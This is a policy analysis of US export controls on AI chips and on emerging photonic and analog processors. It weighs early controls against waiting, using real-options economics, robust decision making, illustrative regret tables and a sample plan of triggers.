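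Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. If each H800 is given the H100's rating, the cluster had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the limit that the November 2026 rule sets for Chinese customers at a foreign data center.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. It was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suits inference. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, officials realized this only as inference became more important, and began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025. Each time officials limited one measure of performance, it was still possible to design a chip that was strong on another.

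The usual argument for imposing controls without notice is that buyers would otherwise stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. But unannounced controls prevent this only if allies act at the same time and nothing leaks. The Dutch government announced its lithography controls in March 2023, started them in September and allowed a grace period until January 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs, so stockpiling may explain only part of the increase.

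Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory chips because they expected US restrictions, which came that December.

Stockpiled machines are less useful for AI than one would expect from their number. Goujon and Kleinhans give the example of a wafer with 20 random defects. If it holds 600 phone processors, 97 percent of them work, but if it holds 66 chips the size of an A100, only 70 percent do. The extra exposures that older machines need add defects, so they lower the yield of large AI chips most.

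### What the chip controls did to each side

The most careful study of the cost to American firms, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2024, examined US suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell. They didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the losses. Triolo quotes the study's conclusion that controls impose "significant costs" on the firms that make the protected technologies. But the study mainly covers controls on named Chinese customers, and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

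Nvidia, by contrast, grew under the controls. Its yearly revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, and its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. The controls did cost it money. In spring 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge after the government stopped sales of the H20. But during the AI boom, other customers were waiting for almost every advanced chip Nvidia could make, so the same rules would cost it far more in a slump.

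Forecasts of larger damage usually assume stricter rules. In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, modeled a complete loss of the Chinese market. It projected that US chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research by about a quarter.

The evidence of Chinese substitution is strongest for chipmaking tools. Triolo, whose consultancy advises companies on China, argues that the controls made Chinese toolmakers competitive even outside China. Revenue at NAURA, the largest of them, doubled between 2022 and 2024. But foreign toolmakers' sales to China also grew steeply in those years, so a larger Chinese market could account for much of NAURA's growth.

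China's shortage of AI chips is the best evidence that the controls still restrict it. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, although it predicts that smuggling and more efficient software will weaken them. Tang and Tran's comparison of licensed H200s with China's own output fits this view. The controls seem to have sped up substitution most where Chinese firms were already close to a competitive product, and to have held China back most elsewhere.

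### What could be undone

American satellite makers recovered their market share within about a decade. Operators have to replace satellites as they wear out, so a company that loses one order can compete for the next. The US space industry also had steady government business, which supplied 55 percent of its domestic revenue in the Air Force study. A photonic start-up with one product and 18 months of cash has neither advantage. If a badly timed control drives away its investors, it may go out of business before the government corrects the mistake.

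A foreign competitor is harder to remove once it has a factory and regular customers. Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites disappeared from the market, but European component makers presumably still knew how to build the parts they had designed. The spread of knowledge, such as advice about a rocket or the code of an encryption program, is the hardest loss to reverse.

Governments can sometimes recover machines. Russia moved the IBM computers out of its weapons laboratory after two years of negotiations, and a Chinese military institute returned a Sun Microsystems computer in 1997. But how long a machine stays useful matters more. The H800s in a Chinese data center become a smaller part of the world's AI computing each year, while a lithography machine can make new chips for 20 years or more. Acting late on tools therefore usually does more harm than acting late on chips.

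The legal form of a control also affects how quickly a government can correct it. Congress wrote the satellite rule into law and took more than 15 years to change it. BIS closed the A800 gap in about one year by revising its own regulation. The president could raise the computer limits without a new law, but a 1997 act at first delayed some increases by six months. At the rate the limits were rising, a typical computer would become about 40 percent faster in that time.

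### Technologies without a market

Satellites, fast computers and AI chips all had large markets when the United States imposed controls on them, so they are imperfect guides to photonic processors. A company with almost no sales has little market share to lose. Controls are more likely to harm research and investment, which the satellite debate mostly overlooked.

In the 2014 BIS survey, among organizations that used the export control system, 28 percent of universities had changed their research spending because of the controls, compared with 9 percent of companies. The university figure represents only about 13 of 46 institutions. Some universities had given up projects because they couldn't freely include foreign students or work with universities abroad. Some companies decided against developing products that they might be able to sell only at home. Photonic computing depends heavily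 on both university groups and young companies.

Export controls on encryption are a closer precedent for controls on new computing hardware than those on satellites, because they applied when secure online commerce was just beginning. They shaped products that engineers were still designing, and their effects continued after the controls ended. A badly chosen security standard for photonic processors could also shape early products and have effects that outlast the standard.

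The "optical computers" entry in the US control list is the closest precedent for early control of a new kind of computing hardware. Since at least 2001, it has covered a product with almost no buyers, with no visible harm or benefit. The 2024 quantum rule is a more serious attempt at early control, but nobody has yet measured its effects.

The 2022 chip rules make delaying controls look more dangerous than it would be for a technology without a market. Chinese companies could stockpile A800s because Nvidia was already making them in volume, but they could not stockpile a photonic processor that existed only as a few samples. Before mass production, the greater risk of waiting is losing know-how, because Chinese companies could still hire the processor's engineers, buy a share in the company or obtain its manufacturing methods, and no later rule would reverse that.

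## Waiting as an option and what it is worth

A government that waits to control photonic or analog processors may permanently lose know-how, but it may also avoid harming an industry to control a technology that fails. Economists call the right to wait a real option, after stock options, which let their owner buy a share later at a fixed price or not buy it at all. If we treat a control as an option, we can estimate what waiting is worth and when a government should stop.

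### Why waiting can have value

The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. An owner who builds now can't reverse the decision after learning that the land was worth more wild, while an owner who waits can still build or leave the land as it is.

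Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the value of waiting in a way that amounts to this:

value of waiting = average value of the best choice in each case − value of the best single choice for all cases.

Waiting can be valuable because it lets the decision maker learn which case is true before choosing, instead of making one choice for all of them. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime, and it excludes any losses caused by the delay itself. Fisher shows that it is mathematically the same value that Dixit and Pindyck (1994) describe in their book on business investment.

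*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building now gains $300. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price rises, and then it gets a factory worth $1,650 for $800. Because the chance of that $850 gain is one half, its expected value, discounted by one year, is $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build immediately.

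The widget price changes regardless of what the firm does, but evidence about photonic processors depends on what companies do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, which happens as a technology grows. Volume production and repeat orders, for example, appear only if companies scale up. An early control that drove away a start-up's investors would also prevent evidence of whether its technology works.

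### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that waiting is also dangerous. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" because companies and customers depend on the technology (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

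The dilemma is weaker when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of pollution, where a process may be new but regulators already know what its emissions do. Post-CMOS hardware partly fits, because officials already know they want to prevent a rival country from getting much more AI computing, although they don't know whether the hardware will work. But the same article attributes the safety record of nuclear power partly to the small number of plants. Photonics looks worse in this respect, because displacing CMOS could move production from a few advanced fabs to many older ones.

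Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which meant keeping several options open and choosing those with a low "control cost," the cost of fixing a mistake. If nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. A rule drafted and held in reserve meets this standard much better than a ban on chipmaking tools.

### A worked example

Suppose displacement has a 5 percent chance and would cost a government 400 if it had no controls in place. The units are arbitrary, and all the figures are invented. Controls imposed now cost 30 and prevent 60 percent of the loss:

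control now = 0.05 × 0.60 × 400 − 30 = 12 − 30 = −18.

The government could instead wait for a signpost that fires in 90 percent of the cases where displacement is coming and in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The government therefore has a 14 percent chance of paying for controls. They still cost 30, but they prevent only 40 percent of the loss because they come later:

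wait = 0.045 × 0.40 × 400 − 0.14 × 30 = 7.2 − 4.2 = 3.

If the government spends 1 now on preparation, it can act faster after the alarm and prevent 55 percent of the loss:

prepare and wait = 0.045 × 0.55 × 400 − 4.2 − 1 = 9.9 − 5.2 = 4.7.

Preparing and waiting is the best of the three, although its lead over plain waiting is small. To see when control now would be better, replace the 5 percent with an unknown chance *p*. Control now is worth 240*p* − 30. Preparing and waiting prevents a loss of 198*p*, and it costs 24*p* + 3 for controls and 1 for preparation, so it is worth 174*p* − 4. The two are equal when

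240*p* − 30 = 174*p* − 4, so *p* = 26/66, or about 39 percent.

Control now breaks even when the chance of displacement is 12.5 percent. Between 12.5 and 39 percent, it would be better than doing nothing but worse than preparing and waiting. A government that used an ordinary cost-benefit test to compare control now only with doing nothing would therefore act much too early. At 39 percent, the expected benefit of control now is more than three times its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, with reasonable figures, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. Below about 2.3 percent, even preparing and waiting loses money, and the government should do nothing.

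### Changing the assumptions

| Assumptions | Control now | Wait | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −18 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Weaker signpost: fires in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones | −18 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slower agency: late controls prevent 20%, or 35% with preparation | −18 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Slower agency, but preparation removes the whole delay | −18 | −0.6 | 4.7 |
| Loss of 4,000 | 90 | 67.8 | 93.8 |
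| Chance of 1% | −27.6 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Chance of 40% | 66 | 45 | 65.6 |

The weaker signpost lowers the value of preparing and waiting by 3.8, and about three-quarters of that loss comes from the extra false alarms. False alarms matter so much because displacement isn't coming in 19 out of 20 cases. A government should therefore put more effort into finding signs that give few false alarms than into finding signs that catch every displacement.

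Reliable signs tend to come late, however. The weaker signpost in the table has the same invented rates as volume production in the earlier Bayes example. Repeat orders from hyperscalers came in 60 percent of true cases there and 6 percent of false ones. If controls were equally effective after either sign, waiting for orders would be worth 3.0, compared with 0.9 for waiting for volume production. But if waiting for orders meant that controls prevented less than about 38 percent of the loss, rather than 55 percent, the government would do better to act on volume production.

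A slow agency makes preparation more valuable if the delay comes from work officials can do in advance, such as writing definitions or finding out what foreign suppliers sell. Preparation then adds more than 5 to the value of waiting, compared with 1.7 under the original figures. It helps much less if the delay comes from ministers who can't agree.

A larger loss strengthens the case for early control. With a 5 percent chance of displacement, however, immediate control is better than preparing and waiting only if the loss exceeds about 4,700, almost 12 times the original figure. Without preparation, that threshold drops to 2,150.

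The cost of control matters more. If a measure prevented the same share of the loss but cost less than about 3.6 instead of 30, the government should adopt it now. Clarifying how 3A090, the AI chip entry, treats optical and analog units might meet that test, since it would affect almost no product on sale, but a ban on laser reactors would not.

### Two things that cannot be undone

The land example has one irreversible step, but technology controls involve two. Waiting avoids the lasting damage that controls can do, but it also gives the technology time to spread to rivals.

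*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models the same conflict for pollution. In one example, a government can spend $2 billion, which it can't recover, to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. If the future were certain, the policy would be worth adopting once each ton in the environment did $16 of damage a year. With a realistic amount of uncertainty, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32, because the damage might fall and make the $2 billion a waste. Permanent damage is a reason to act sooner. In another version, where the amount of pollution is uncertain, the government should act at 13 million tons if nature removes 2 percent a year, but at 6.7 million if the pollution never goes away.

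The worked example also shows both effects. If the government could recover the whole cost of its controls whenever displacement didn't happen, control now would be worth 10.5, compared with about 7.6 for preparing and waiting. If instead the cost can't be recovered but the technology doesn't spread during the wait, late controls would prevent 60 percent of the loss, just as early ones do. Waiting would then be worth 6.6 even without preparation, and control now would still be worth −18.

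For photonic and analog processors, the case for waiting currently seems stronger than the case for control. The companies developing them are small enough that a badly timed rule could ruin them, and China already has its own researchers and products, so a US control could prevent only part of the technology's spread. This could change quickly if one American company moved well ahead of the rest, because its engineers and manufacturing methods would then be worth protecting before its product went on sale.

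### What preparation consists of

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a company that is considering new AI systems: deploy now, run a cheap pilot, or wait. Piloting and waiting both keep the decision open, but the company learns about its own operations only by piloting. An export control agency can learn in the same way by preparing. While drafting a definition, for example, it may discover that it can't tell a photonic processor from an optical switch.

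Nobody has published a budget for such work. BIS's recent budget was $235 million for 585 funded positions, or roughly $400,000 per position. The estimates below use that figure, with an allowance for equipment and data.

| Item | Contents | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted rules | Definitions, thresholds and the text of an interim final rule, with a yearly review | $0.5 million to $1 million |
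| Classification tests | A reference model, a test method and laboratory time on real machines | $3 million to $5 million |
| Agreements with allies | Shared definitions and matching drafts, starting with Britain and Germany | $1 million, plus any concessions |
| Supplier maps | Who makes the lasers, wafers, reactors and control chips, and who buys them | $1.5 million to $2 million |

The total cost is $6 million to $9 million a year, or $30 million to $45 million over five years. The annual figure is less than 4 percent of that BIS budget. In the worked example, a correct alarm occurs in 4.5 percent of cases, and preparation then prevents an extra 15 percent of the loss, so it saves 0.675 percent of the loss on average. At that rate, five years of preparation is worth its cost if displacement without preparation would cost more than about $4 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia's charge over the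 H20 was about as large, at $4.5 billion, so officials have already acted as if chip controls were worth such sums.

The agreements with allies would probably help most, since a US rule alone might not stop Lumai or Q.ANT from selling. They also take longest to reach, and an agency can't speed them up by working harder after an alarm. The tests cost the most because they need machines and engineers, but the United States could share the work with Britain's ARIA laboratory.

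Draft rules take little work to write but go out of date, as the entry for optical computers did, so someone would have to check each draft against new products every year. A leaked draft could also frighten investors almost as much as a real rule. BIS could reduce that risk by keeping the thresholds confidential and publishing only the test method, which companies could use in their own marketing.

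### Controls that are hard to repeal

Real-options models assume that a government weighs costs and benefits and then acts, but export controls are political. Officials who impose one may find it hard to remove, because nobody wants to be blamed for relaxing a rule aimed at China. In the 1998 paper, Pindyck writes that governments are unlikely to be able to revise environmental rules often, but he calls it "extreme" to assume that they never could. The economist Charles Sims groups political inflexibility with sunk costs and notes that together they often affect timing more than irreversible environmental damage does. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if controls are hard to repeal.

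Every control could be set to expire after a few years unless the government renewed it. If this halved the cost of controls in cases where displacement didn't happen, control now would improve from −18 to about −3.8, and preparing and waiting from 4.7 to 6.1. The end date helps early control more because early control is usually a mistake, but it doesn't change which choice is best.

Politics can also stop a government from acting when the signpost fires. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a delayed decision is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act and a meaningful decision to make later. A future government might trade away a photonics control, as the United States did with its 2025 limits on chip design software. If the government acted on only half the alarms, preparing and waiting would be worth 1.9 instead of 4.7. If it acted on fewer than about 37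 percent, preparation would not be worth its cost.

A trigger is more believable if the government will still want to act when it fires. In the original example, the chance of displacement after an alarm is 32 percent, so prepared controls would prevent an expected loss of 71 at a cost of 30. If the signpost instead fires in 60 percent of cases where displacement is coming and 30 percent of cases where it is not, the chance after an alarm is under 10 percent, and the same controls would prevent an expected loss of 21. Since that is less than the controls cost, the government would be right to back out, and companies could predict that it would.

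Koh and Sanguanmoo look for rules that a regulator would follow even without committing to them in advance. In their model, the best such rule is a limit on how fast a technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The result doesn't transfer directly to export controls, because their regulator oversees a company that ignores some of the harm it causes, not a rival country. But a yearly cap on exports that officials could tighten or relax would work similarly and be less abrupt than a ban.

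### Stockpiling before the trigger

An announced trigger would give buyers another reason to stockpile, as Chinese companies did before several earlier controls. In early 2023, Pan reported in *Tech war* that Chinese chipmakers were buying tools, spare parts and materials while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were still negotiating their agreement. That October, as the United States updated its controls, China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to customs data reported by Cao.

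Chinese companies also rushed to buy Samsung's high-bandwidth memory in 2024. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* cites reports that they bought 7 million chips, likely worth over $1 billion, in the last month before the US controls. If an AI processor needs eight of these chips, that is enough for about 875,000 processors.

In the worked example, waiting remains worthwhile unless stockpiling makes prepared controls much less effective. If stockpiling cut the share of the loss that these controls prevent from 55 to 45 percent, preparing and waiting would still be worth 2.9. That value would reach zero if the share fell to about 29 percent. Stockpiling on the scale of the memory purchases could reduce the share that far, but only if the product were already available in large numbers.

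A government could publish the kinds of evidence it will consider and keep the exact trigger level secret, but then nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had ignored their own trigger. It could also have an interim final rule ready and arrange for allies to act on the same day. Triggering controls after a successful independent test of sample machines, rather than after volume production begins, would leave buyers much less to hoard but would also set off more false alarms.

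## Choosing a policy when the odds are disputed

The worked example used a 5 percent chance of displacement, but nobody knows the real figure. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are, how the system works or how to value the results. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out a method for such cases, called robust decision making, in the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The analyst looks for the futures in which each policy would fail, instead of trying to estimate which future is most likely.

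### Searching for failures

The analyst starts with four lists:

- the policies a government could adopt
- the uncertainties it can't control
- the measures people would use to judge the result
- the possible relationships that connect these, usually written as a computer model

For chip controls, the uncertainties might include the speed of photonic processors and whether Germany joins a control. The measures might include how much AI computing China gains and how many sales allied firms lose.

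A computer then runs each policy through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions and scores it by its regret:

regret = result of the best policy for that future − result of this policy.

A policy is robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and measures. The analyst has the computer search for futures in which the leading policy does badly, works out what those futures have in common, revises the policy and searches again.

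Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this using a simple model of a century of environmental policy in a rich North and a poor South. Every fixed rate of cutting pollution failed in some plausible futures. They then tried a target that required pollution per unit of output to stop rising by 2010. It looked robust until a search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy. So they added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target if meeting it cost more than 1 percent of a region's output.

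The revised policy had large regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Nobody could say how likely those 51 were, so Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely they would have to be to change the choice of policy. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined chance of only about 18 percent. Policymakers would then only have to debate whether the real chance is higher or lower than that. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their model was too simple to support actual policy.

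An earlier study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), whose design Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, applied the method to technology policy. It compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two, in a simulated economy whose energy users made different choices and affected one another. Robalino and Lempert used a computer to select 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then varied the five assumptions that mattered most. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and if the technology either improved with scale or became better understood as people adopted it. It was the better choice whenever serious climate damage and these economic effects both had at least a moderate chance, so people who disagreed about the exact odds could still agree on the policy.

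RAND has also used the method for the Pentagon's choice of munitions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found one strategy that held up across a wide range of futures.

People working on AI policy have mostly borrowed the method's vocabulary. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants play senior US officials during an AI crisis. Each crisis also serves as a signpost, and the exercises aim to identify which response plans to write in advance. Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting with members of Congress about warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying the full method to AI risks, but no published study seems to have done so for chip controls.

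### Regret in the chip example

The payoffs from the worked example are enough for a small version with four futures, defined by whether displacement happens and whether the signpost is triggered.

| Policy | No shift, no alarm | No shift, false alarm | Shift with warning | Shift without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare and wait | 1 | 31 | 21 | 211 | 211 |
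| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| *Chance in the example* | *85.5%* | *9.5%* | *4.5%* | *0.5%* | |

If the shift comes with warning, for example, controlling now costs 30 and leaves 160 of the loss, for a total of 190. Preparing and waiting costs 31 and leaves 180, for a total of 211, so its regret is 21.

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule favors the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best alternative would have. Here the rule favors imposing controls now, although another policy has a better expected value at a 5 percent chance of displacement. It even ranks doing nothing above preparing and waiting, because the money spent on preparation is wasted if the warning never comes.

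This result depends on the shift without warning. If monitoring caught every shift, the largest regret of preparing and waiting would fall from 211 to 31, the regret from a false alarm. That is only 1 more than the largest regret of control now. If officials also spent 5 on checking each alarm and exposed every false one before imposing controls, the regret from a false alarm would fall to 6 and the regret in a shift with warning would rise to 26. Officials following the rule would then choose preparing and waiting. Better monitoring can therefore change the choice, but no real monitoring is perfect, and the rule gives a one-in-a-million chance of a missed shift the same weight as a likely one.

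Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret can be too sensitive to remote dangers. They add that it ignores how many people hold a view, and that participants can manipulate it by lying about how likely they think each future is. They therefore also calculate break-even odds. In the chip example, if the other three futures keep their relative chances, it is better to control now only if a shift without warning has at least about a 10 percent chance, which is 20 times the chance in the example.

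### Probabilities by the back door

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that regret depends on which policies are on the list. In the chip example, adding an option that isn't chosen can reverse the decision. Suppose again that monitoring catches every shift, without the extra checks. With only two choices, the largest regret is 29 for control now and 21 for preparing and waiting, so the rule selects preparing and waiting. If doing nothing is also an option, those figures become 30 and 31, and the rule selects control now.

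They would rather judge policies against a fixed standard, such as a maximum acceptable loss. This avoids the reversal, but the dispute is then over which standard to use. With all four futures back in the table, control meets a loss limit of 200 in every future. If the limit is 20, control fails in every future, and doing nothing passes in more futures than any other policy.

They also discuss a more basic objection. If a robust policy is one that does well in most futures, an analyst has to decide how to count the futures, and the count works like a probability. Counting the four futures in the table equally gives displacement a chance of one half, and the average regret is then 15 for control now and 66 for preparing and waiting. An analyst who split "no shift, no alarm" into 20 different ways for a photonic start-up to fail would rank preparing and waiting ahead of control now.

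One reply is to count probability estimates instead of futures. Exactly one future on a complete list will happen, so weights on futures behave like probabilities. But if the evidence is too thin to justify any exact figure, none of the estimates has to be correct, and counting how many of them favor a policy doesn't assign a hidden probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest this reply but aren't sure it will persuade people. They think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures, as they usually do. The objection is weaker against a break-even figure, which states the probability openly so that anyone can dispute it.

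### Expected value with a range

The philosopher John Broome would have governments still use expected value, based on their best guess at the probabilities. But Mogensen and Thorstad explain that the best policy for one guess may be terrible under others that the evidence also allows. If experts put the chance of displacement anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, for example, a government can reduce this danger by calculating expected value across that range.

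| Policy | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Value at 20% | Furthest below the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | −27.6 | −18 | 18 | 27.6 |
| Prepare and wait | −2.3 | 4.7 | 30.8 | 2.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 |

Preparing and waiting is always close to the best choice. If the signpost missed half of all shifts instead of a tenth, control now would be slightly better at 20 percent, but preparing and waiting would still always be within about 3 of the best policy.

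Several rules for choosing a policy from a range of odds disagree with each other. A government that judged each policy by its worst value would do nothing. Mogensen and Thorstad criticize such rules for giving the most extreme estimates too much influence. A more permissive rule accepts any policy that is best somewhere in the range, which allows both doing nothing and preparing. Neither rule selects early control. With these invented payoffs, people whose estimates of the odds differ by a factor of 20 can still agree to reject early control, and they only need to argue about whether the chance is above or below about 2.3 percent.

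This seems a better basis for chip policy than minimax regret. The search for failures is still useful because it shows what to fix in the plan.

### Signposts and triggers as planning tools

According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, signposts come from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify those that are both essential and likely to fail. They then choose signposts that would show an assumption failing, "shaping" actions that help it hold, and "hedging" actions that prepare for its failure.

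Chip controls depend on the assumption that competitive AI processors need advanced fabs. Volume production of optical computing dies on a mature node would be a signpost that this assumption was failing. Drafting an export rule in advance is a hedge against that failure. Shaping, which means acting to keep the assumption true, is harder here because a government has little control over what physics allows or what foreign engineers build.

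*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines signposts with a map of what to do next. A trigger is the signpost level at which a planned action begins. A tipping point is the condition under which a policy no longer meets its goal. The policy's "sell-by date" is when that condition occurs, and it varies by scenario.

One test of the method used a heavily simplified version of a decision the Dutch government faced about water supply and flood defenses in the Rhine delta. The plan had to prevent floods and limit water shortages to about one year in ten for a century. The scenarios for 2100 included a sea level rise of 35 to 85 centimeters and a population of 12 to 24 million. Existing policy would meet these targets for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about 10. The map also showed which choices rule out others. For example, if officials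 kept a large lake at its present level and pumped floodwater out, they could no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water.

Estimating the earliest date the current policy could fail helps to set a trigger for replacing it, because the replacement has to be ready by then. Suppose uncontrolled photonic processors could start to matter in China in January 2031 at the earliest. If a new rule took 27 months, as the rule on peptide synthesizers did, BIS would have to start by October 2028. If it already had a finished draft and agreement among allies, it could wait much longer and learn more before acting.

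### A sample plan for chip controls

A plan needs a goal that officials can measure. One possible goal is for post-CMOS processors not covered by the controls to supply less than a tenth of China's AI computing, measured by speed on a reference model. The levels below are illustrative, and officials would have to set their own.

In 2027 BIS would clarify how 3A090 treats optical and analog units and chips without non-planar transistors. It would also draft an interim final rule, agree on matching text with Britain and Germany, and pay for independent tests. It would ask allied toolmakers for yearly reports on sales of photonic equipment, and leave all other measures until a trigger occurred.

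| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response | Review or end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | A complete machine runs a current open language model accurately and matches an H200 per dollar | Letters requiring the American companies involved to get licenses before sharing unpublished manufacturing methods with China | Ends after one year unless renewed |
| Volume production | Foundries make enough dies for 10,000 such processors a year | Interim final rule on exports of the processors, with matching rules in Britain and Germany | Ends after two years unless renewed |
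| Repeat orders | A hyperscaler places a second, larger order and serves paying users | Processors join the remote-access rule; foundries start counting optical parts | Ends after three years unless renewed |
| Use inside China | Post-CMOS processors supply 5 percent of China's AI computing | Allied controls on reactors for laser material; review of whether the older chip controls still achieve enough | Review every year |
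| No progress | No machine has passed the test by the end of 2030 | Toolmakers' reports stop; BIS only keeps its drafts current | Restarts if a machine passes |

The response to a successful test comes early because the loss of know-how is the hardest to reverse. The trigger for use inside China is set at half the goal's limit to leave time to act. Reaching this trigger also prompts a review of the older controls, because limits on GPU sales would then cost American firms the same revenue while denying China less.

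Officials could hold the first full review in January 2028 and check whether Lightelligence and Q.ANT had delivered the products they have promised for 2027.

The plan's weak point, as in the regret table, is a shift that goes undetected. For example, a hyperscaler might secretly use its own photonic processor. To detect this, Commerce could require owners of very large data centers to report confidentially any processor that does most of its arithmetic outside digital logic.

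A secret Chinese program would be much harder to detect, but early export controls would also do less to stop it. The table assumes that control now prevents 60 percent of the loss even when a shift comes without warning. If the processor were designed and built in China, that share might be closer to 10 percent. The total cost would then be 390 for control now and 401 for preparing and waiting. The regret from preparing and waiting, which decided the minimax result, would fall from 211 to 11.
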